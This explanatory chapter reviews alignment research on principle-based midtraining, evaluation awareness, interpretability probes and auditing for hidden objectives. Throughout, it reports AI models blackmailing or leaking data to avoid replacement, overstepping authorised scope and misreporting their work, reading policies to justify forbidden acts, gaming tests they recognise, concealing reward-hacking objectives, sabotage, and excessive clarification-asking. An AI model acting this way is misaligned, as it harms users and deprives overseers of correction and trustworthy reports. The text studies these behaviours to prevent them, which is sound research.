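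On the third achievement, a participant in the discussion asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them, and what observation would distinguish the two. Another replied that current models do care about our preferences to some extent, but that the important question is whether they would do so robustly. He meant that they should keep caring in new situations and under much stronger optimisation, and that this care should not have to compete with other aims. He would become more optimistic if developers made models that users couldn't talk into breaking their guidelines, without relying on separate filters to catch failures.

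## What training on stated principles changes

In 2026 several research groups tested whether models behave better in unfamiliar situations when trained on text that explains the developer's principles as well as on examples of good conduct. Most used synthetic document training, as Højmark and colleagues did to change what o3 believed about its grader. This time the documents described how the model itself should behave, and usually why. Developers tend to add such documents in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

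### Two explanations for the same cheese

Suppose a developer wants a model to favour things that ordinary people can afford, but her only examples are conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit a concern for affordability. They also fit a liking for American things, or a taste in cheese that means nothing more. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether documents could decide which of these a model learns:

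1. They wrote two model specs that endorsed the same cheese preferences. One justified them by affordability and the other by pro-American values.
2. They generated a varied set of documents discussing each spec, and trained one copy of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on each set.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.
4. They tested both copies on subjects that the conversations had never touched.

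The first copy consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the conversations seemed to strengthen whatever value the documents had attached to them. This is possible because the documents had already changed the weights that the cheese training started from.

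The food company could try the same thing with its training questions about spoiled food, where the right answer was always to throw the food away. If documents explain that the assistant tells people whether food is safe, and reassures them when it is, the assistant should be less likely to learn to always tell people to throw food away.

An outside group got weaker results. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and asked whether documents and examples did more together than the sum of what each did alone. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the joint effect is:

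T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

With invented numbers, a model might choose the affordable item at a rate of 0.50 with neither kind of training, 0.52 with cheese only, 0.55 with documents only and 0.70 with both. The joint effect is then 0.70 − 0.52 − 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.13. The real effects were these:

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
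| Llama | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| Gemma | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Nemo | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Granite | +0.08 | +0.06 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive, one is marginal, and the other five could be zero. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. Their measure is stricter than the original claim, since documents could change a model's values without the cheese. They also trained each version only once. But the model with the largest effect for one value had none for the other, so a developer can't assume the cheese result will appear in her model.

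### A model about to lose its job

Li and colleagues also tried the method on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handled a company's email, learned from the messages that the company might replace it, and could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations with a single question and answer, but in the test the model had to use tools and read long messages, and behaving well meant accepting its own replacement.

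The spec for this experiment covered self-preservation. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers with written reasoning, imitating the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

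| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

These figures are well supported. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and measured 3 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 11 per cent for Qwen3 after both kinds of training. When they retrained Qwen2.5 from the published description, they measured 6 per cent with the documents and 44 per cent without.

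The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the documents, because full deliberative alignment also includes reinforcement learning. The spec also covered the temptation that the test presents, so the models had been trained on the subject, although the setting was new to them.

The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same performance, so a developer could use 2,000 conversations instead of 80,000, but would also need the documents. Qwen3 needed about one-sixtieth as many examples with plain answers and one-tenth as many when the answers included reasoning.

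With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero misbehaviour, so the test can't distinguish them at that point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the documents' advantage might not last through the much longer reasoning training that leading models receive.

### Refusing, and explaining the refusal

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to the models' alignment training, nearly all of which consisted of chat with no examples of an agent using tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when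 the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

As a first remedy, they generated situations much like the test, each offering the assistant an unethical way to achieve its goal, and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't take that option. This had little effect, even though every transcript showed the right action. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, apparently because that model was bad at evaluating such situations.

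Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on three tests |
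|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Correct refusals | About 30 million | 15% |
| Correct refusals with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The training sets in the second and third rows demonstrate the same action. A developer who recorded only whether the assistant misbehaved when given the chance would see no difference between them, yet training on one left five times as much misbehaviour as training on the other. From the refusals, the assistant learned a habit of thinking about ethics that carried over into new situations, much as the model in Azarbal and colleagues' study learned a habit of thinking about gaming from honest answers.

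The result in the last row is more impressive because the training conversations look very little like the test. In those conversations a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, while in the test the assistant has to act. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on situations close to the test improved behaviour elsewhere less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such situations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so its blackmail score had become a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

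To produce the advice, one Claude model drafted an answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. So much of the improvement came from the written principles, which the model applied when it revised its drafts. It is less clear which feature of the rewritten answers mattered, since careful revision improves an answer in many ways besides making its reasons explicit.

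### Documents, stories and later rewards

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Stories can include a character's reasons as well as its actions, and in many of these the narrator described how the AI kept its composure or set a boundary in an ordinary difficult conversation. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but with a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

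Kutasov and colleagues next checked whether reinforcement learning would remove this effect. They trained four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already trained on the constitutional documents, with the same reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Every version improved, and the three trained on the documents stayed ahead. However, those rewards favoured roughly the same conduct as the documents. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards in tasks that encourage it.

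They also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without being guided by it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the document better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could improve recall and conduct separately. The models also answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, as if they had learned some of what they knew about Claude as facts about someone else. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference.

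A reader of Li and colleagues' study raised a related worry about when this training happens. A model that already has some idea of what it is may take such documents as information about what its trainers want to see, and play along. In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues trained base models, which had not yet learned to be assistants. For the misalignment tests, they used models that had already learned to be assistants, because they wanted to know whether the method could repair finished models.

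Most of these results come from Anthropic or from researchers in its fellowship programme. The best scores are also so close to zero that the tests are of little use for comparing methods. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored zero on the blackmail tests, though Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that it is safe elsewhere.

### Mixed results from other developers

Cho and colleagues midtrained a base model of 120 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the cheese experiment, on documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution. They generated 394 million tokens of these documents, mixed them evenly with ordinary text, and compared the results with a version trained only on ordinary text. The models trained on the documents blackmailed less often. The difference was 18.5 percentage points immediately after midtraining, 18.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and 17.5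 after some further training on mathematics. Changing the order in which the values appeared or adding passages of explicit reasoning made little lasting difference.

Baines and colleagues say the study found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model has to resist pressure or conflict. The documents at first helped models hold their position when a user pushed back and choose well when two values conflicted, but these gains did not last through supervised fine-tuning. The effect on blackmail did last, which is odd because that test also puts a model under pressure. Cho and colleagues did not try putting the same content in fine-tuning examples, so the study doesn't show that midtraining is the best stage for it.

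OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported a discouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well. A second copy got the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third got none. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training.

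On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests of agents, average scores did not differ significantly. One possible explanation is that reading about AI misconduct of either sort made the subject more prominent for the model, which made it easier for later training to improve its behaviour. The results count against the idea that a model simply imitates the AIs it reads about. They are weaker evidence about stated principles, because the documents were stories about how AIs had acted rather than a spec for the model to follow.

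A team at Google DeepMind adapted the new methods to Gemini 3 Flash and published its results in June 2026. Fine-tuning on conversations that displayed the desired traits helped on all four of the team's safety tests, and midtraining on documents helped on most of them. Before that, the team had spent many weeks on midtraining without useful results, and it often damaged the model's abilities. The early models could list the traits before they showed them in conversation.

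One of its failures closely resembles that of the assistant that throws everything away. To teach "appropriate agency", the team wrote examples in which a user's request was unclear and the model asked what the user meant. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when someone wanted to know what 1 + 1 is. The team had stated the trait correctly, but its examples included only situations where the model should ask, so the rule "ask first" fitted all of them. The team thought the document that eventually worked best was one that also explained when to set a trait aside.

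Reward can teach broad good conduct without any such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning. Their model did better than one given the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on conversations about health alone also improved behaviour in other fields. The developers still put the traits into words to build the conversations, but the result casts doubt on whether the trained model itself has to read an explanation.

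### A charter the model knows but doesn't follow

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly documents fix a model's goal by inventing a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Documents for one group of models described clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew must be skilled enough and must not have already sailed three times that week, and the clerk gives the voyage to the qualified crew that has had the least work that year. Documents for another group described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the right crew under the charter was always also the cheapest.

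When the researchers later made the two rules disagree, the training documents largely determined which rule the model followed. GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if it had been trained on documents about prices. The cheese experiment showed the same effect less clearly.

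Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. After this change, the model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it only 13 per cent of the time. The reverse experiment lowered the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent.

A rough calculation makes the fall less surprising. If the documents set odds of 90 to 10 in favour of the charter, the 8,028 ambiguous examples leave those odds unchanged because they fit both rules. The other 164 examples then have to cut the odds by a factor of about 60 to bring them down to 13 to 87. A cut of about 2.5 per cent per example is enough, since 1.025 multiplied by itself 164 times is a little under 60. Real training doesn't update odds this neatly, but the ambiguous examples don't reinforce the documents,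 however many there are.

The model arguably learned what its examples taught, since every example that distinguished the two rules favoured price. A developer might also want demonstrations to correct a document that had misled the model. But real training data contains mistakes, and nobody can promise that mistakes favouring the same rule will make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Balanced mistakes also did harm. When a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured price, both groups of models held less firmly to what they had read.

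Li and colleagues had reported that midtraining made models resistant to contradictory examples. In the replication with Qwen2.5, replacing 2 per cent of the fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the spec raised misbehaviour from 6 to 31 per cent. Misbehaviour was 65 per cent without the midtraining documents, so the documents still helped considerably. When 20 per cent of the answers were contradictory, the model with the documents misbehaved as often as it had before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80 per cent of the answers were contradictory.

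None of this would have shown up in conversation. After the 164 contrary examples, the clerk trained on the charter could still recite its clauses, and it claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as often as before. In an experiment that used reinforcement learning instead of imitation of examples, a Gemma model that reasoned before answering often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have seen in the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

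Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect here but preserved it in Anthropic's experiment. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's tasks rewarded harmless conduct, which the constitution also calls for, while the clerk's tasks rewarded a choice that fitted the charter and the price equally well. With the Gemma model, training on the clerk's tasks led both the charter-trained version and the one without charter training to favour price.

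#### Rules without examples

Documents are most useful to a developer if they can teach a rule that the fine-tuning examples don't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that now all followed the charter but didn't cover two of its seven clauses. Documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the missing clauses from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly, with or without documents. When the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions, the gains shrank.

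The result was worse with "Python 4", a made-up programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. Models trained on text about the language, and then trained to apply four of its rules, got better at those four but became less likely to apply four others that had appeared only in the text.

Models follow an unfamiliar principle much better when it is in the prompt. When Bell and colleagues tested their self-revising models on principles held out of training, a judging model preferred their answers to those produced with an ordinary system prompt in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The advantage extended to professional standards in medicine and finance, and serious violations became rarer. A model must recall a principle stored only in its weights before it can apply it, whereas these models had learned to check each draft against a list in the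 prompt.

The charter experiments all use a few families of models, mostly with one training run each, and an invented task with no moral weight. Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than the published ones, but the experiments still give a fair idea of what the published methods can do.

### Reading a policy to permit what it forbids

Suppose the food company's spec includes the line "Protect users from unsafe food," and the assistant learns from an email that a cheaper model will replace it. It could reason that the cheaper model will give worse advice and users will fall ill, so the spec requires it to stop the replacement by any available means. It would be quoting the spec accurately to justify something the company would never have accepted.

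Li and colleagues found this kind of reasoning, which they call *policy misuse*, when they compared three versions of a spec. All three contained the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added many subrules, and the third added the reasons for each rule, at about the same length as the subrules. They generated the same amount of training text from each spec, so the longer specs did not produce more training. They also used fine-tuning examples with written reasoning, which let them see how the models justified their actions.

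| Spec | Policy misuse in Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Both additions also reduced misbehaviour overall. In this test, an explanation gave the model less room to argue itself into an exception, though one might expect it to give more. This is probably because a bare rule doesn't state its purpose, so a model can supply its own, whereas an explanation rules out many of the purposes it might choose. Subrules rule out only the misreadings that their author anticipated.

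For Qwen3, the difference between subrules and reasons is just two percentage points, on one kind of test. The measure also depends on what the models wrote, and training on well-reasoned answers could teach a model not to write down a bad argument. The result is decent evidence that a spec should include reasons, but it doesn't show that a developer can leave out the rules, since every version of the spec had them.

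Larger models misread instructions as well. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The second reason contradicted some of its instructions, which had said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

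### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the second. Both goals are easy to state, for example as "stay within what the user authorised" and "don't give up at the first obstacle". They conflict only when the obstacle is something like a missing permission, and neither specifies how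 much initiative the model should take with other obstacles. If training rewards finished tasks more reliably than it penalises overstepping, the model will probably learn to overstep.

OpenAI has not established that this is what happened, so the case is poor evidence about any one training method. But OpenAI has a long published spec and helped develop the practice of training models to reason from written policy, and its model still didn't reliably respect the limits of its instructions. To fix this, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

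OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its similar scores are weaker evidence that it behaves similarly in ordinary use.

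## Testing which concept a system has learned

A good test result is evidence that a system has learned the intended concept rather than a proxy only if a system following the proxy would probably have done badly. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores would be better evidence of its ordinary conduct if a model that behaved worse with real users would also have scored worse.

### How much one success is worth

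Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Write P(result | concept) for the probability of a test result if the system follows the intended concept, and P(result | proxy) for its probability if the system follows the proxy. Then:

odds of concept to proxy afterwards = odds before × P(result | concept) / P(result | proxy)

Suppose the food company thinks its assistant is equally likely to have learned "say whether the food is safe" or "tell people to throw it away". The assistant then answers a thousand questions about spoiled food correctly. Both rules predict those answers equally well, so the company should still give each rule a 50 per cent chance.

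Next, someone asks about the grainy honey. An assistant with the intended concept would have a 95 per cent chance of answering correctly, allowing for occasional mistakes, and one with the proxy would have a 5 per cent chance. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the assistant has the intended concept by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises the probability to 95 per cent.

But the assistant may recognise the honey question as a test, and may answer tests correctly whichever rule it follows elsewhere. Both hypotheses then give a correct answer a probability of 95 per cent, so the figure falls back to 50 per cent.

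An assistant that has learned the proxy may recognise some tests but not others. If it recognises a test with probability q, and behaves well when it does, it passes with probability 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q).

| Chance of recognising the test (q) | Chance that the proxy passes | Probability of the intended concept after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% | 5% |
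| 50% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 52% | 26% |
| 100% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

When q is 50 per cent, a pass has lost most of its value, but a failure is still strong evidence that the system has learned the proxy. Developers should therefore take failures seriously even on a test they don't trust to clear a model.

Adding more questions may not help much. Suppose q is 50 per cent and the assistant passes ten test questions. If it recognises each question independently of the others, the ten passes raise the probability that it learned the intended concept above 99 per cent. If the questions share a style, so that it recognises either all of them or none, the probability stays at about 67 per cent however many questions the company adds.

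### Cases where the candidates disagree

A behavioural test puts the system in a situation where the candidate concepts imply different actions, and records what it does. The developer lists the concepts that fit the training data and looks for cases that separate them. The developer keeps those cases out of training because training can improve a test score without improving conduct elsewhere, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail. The distinguishing levels in the maze games can be used as test cases.

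In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, then examined the network's behavior in about 5,000 mazes at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner.

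The network chose the cheese about 71 per cent of the time, which neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" would predict. Its choice depended on the maze, and it was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. A simple formula using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the cheese to the junction, predicted the choice correctly in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Someone who had seen the network reach the cheese in a single maze would have assigned a 95 per cent probability to a false hypothesis, because the calculation included only two hypotheses and both were wrong.

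The honey question has the same weakness. An assistant that had learned to reassure people about any food in a jar would also pass. Suppose the company had initially given that rule a probability of 10 per cent and each of the other two possibilities 45 per cent. A correct answer about honey would raise the probability of the intended concept to 78 per cent and that of the jar rule to 17 per cent. A question about a jar of mouldy jam would distinguish the jar rule from the intended concept, but only a developer who had thought of the jar rule would know to ask it.

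When answers are open-ended, another model often has to judge whether the system passed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests. There were 413 test records, and the rest came from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families,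 the newest model scored highest.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. The figures also depend on the choice of records. All of the judging models found real sessions with one Claude model more natural than those with other models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

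The calculation above assumed that a system behaves well when it recognises a test. An OpenAI study of November 2026 found the opposite in one case. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test attempts, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

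The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the attempts in which they correctly guessed the aim, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because a warning then looked like one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result means that a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that models behave worse in real use than their scores indicate.

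Other models do behave better when told they are being tested. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task, but in only 7 per cent when a line at the start said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and used a task chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

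*Value Leakage (2026)*, a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that a similar notice reduced the bias in almost all models that received it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being in a test to open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Telling a model that it is in a test may have effects that a passing remark in its own reasoning does not.

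In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tries to count the cases where awareness of being tested matters. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings from inside the network linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the calculation needs the probability that a misaligned model passes once it has recognised the test, which a count of recognitions doesn't provide.

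An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)*. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

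### Finding a concept inside the network

Researchers can also look for the concept in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A common tool is a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a food is safe. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the network represents something correlated with that property. However, the network may not use that representation to produce its output.

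Let s be 1 if a food is safe and −1 if it isn't, and let o be 1 if it is old and −1 if it is fresh. Suppose the assistant's network computes both numbers and tells people to keep the food when K is positive:

K = a·s − b·o

With a = 0 and b = 1, the assistant follows the rule about old food. For the honey, s and o are both 1, so K is −1 and the assistant says to throw it away. With a = 2 and b = 1, K is 1 and the assistant says to keep it. A probe could read s with perfect accuracy from either network, although only the second uses s.

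The researcher can tell the two networks apart by intervening on s, changing it from 1 to −1 inside the network while leaving o alone and letting the computation continue. In the first network, K stays at −1, so the advice doesn't change. In the second, K drops from 1 to −3, and the advice changes to throwing the honey away.

Probes are subject to underdetermination too, so the probe's training set also needs cases like the honey. If every old food in the set were unsafe and every fresh one safe, a probe that read o with the sign reversed would look just like one that read s.

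Mini and colleagues intervened in this way on their maze network. The network has 128 grids of activations at its halfway point, and in 11 of these they found that the high values followed the cheese around the maze. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in the 11 grids with values from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that other maze, the network's preferred move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent. The second figure is a control, because swapping activations disturbs a network somewhat regardless of what they represent. The difference is good evidence that the grids influence the choice by representing the cheese's position.

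The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked better for some locations than others. Moving the cheese itself worked better than changing the activation, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in other ways. A failed intervention is therefore hard to interpret, because the network may not use the concept, or it may have a second representation that does the same job.

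#### The same test in language models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a large difference between what a language model represents and what it outputs. They studied six open models and built a probe by comparing activations after pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions better than chance, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on the same scale as before.

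Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to a set of honesty questions gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The probe's reading for a question was also a poor predictor of whether the response would mention a test. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than the correlation for a random direction in the network.

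When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, remarks about tests increased by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the representation could affect the output, even though it ordinarily predicted almost nothing about it. Such an intervention doesn't show how much a representation affects behaviour at its normal strength, and a strong push may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. At some settings, one model returned empty responses. The experiment also measured only talk about tests, not whether the models became more honest.

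Anthropic has used interventions to estimate how a model would behave if it were less aware of tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, chiefly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Other results changed little. The increase could mean that the model behaves somewhat worse with real users than in tests. But considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects misuse in any setting. In that case, suppressing these representations removes a safeguard, and the result is weaker evidence about ordinary conduct. The intervention does not show which explanation is correct.

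### Searching for a hidden objective

The maze researchers knew that they were looking for cheese, but someone auditing a new model may not know what it has learned. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find out. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it did so, and four teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found the objective.

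The objective is a good example of a proxy, since reward models stand in for human judgment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on documents describing about 50 supposed biases, such as favoring film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited these biases, using examples that covered all but five.

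The finished model also exploited the five held-out biases. This would be expected if it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, but not if it had learned only a collection of separate habits. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well to the held-out biases, so the training method seems to have affected which of the two a model learned.

Asking the model didn't help, because it had been trained to conceal the objective and almost never admitted it, even to a questioner who already knew it. Inside the network, the researchers found a feature that became active when the model recommended a film or added a decimal place, and also when it read the original documents. This is a promising lead for an auditor, but the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers didn't report changing it to see whether the behaviour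 stopped. They were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team identify the objective.

#### Automated auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, gave the original game to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it may do less well on others.

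*AuditBench* is a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examines each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour is right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to complete.

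Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. In one case, one of these tools correctly picked out features about competitive programming in a model that secretly wrote programs to fit the test cases, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never worked out what the features meant.

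Investigators' success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Across all tools, they succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. All of these behaviours were deliberately instilled by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a proxy acquired gradually over months of reward.

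Anthropic has also tested its own procedure for auditing models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts hid this evidence, and the auditor found it by reading the worst transcripts himself.

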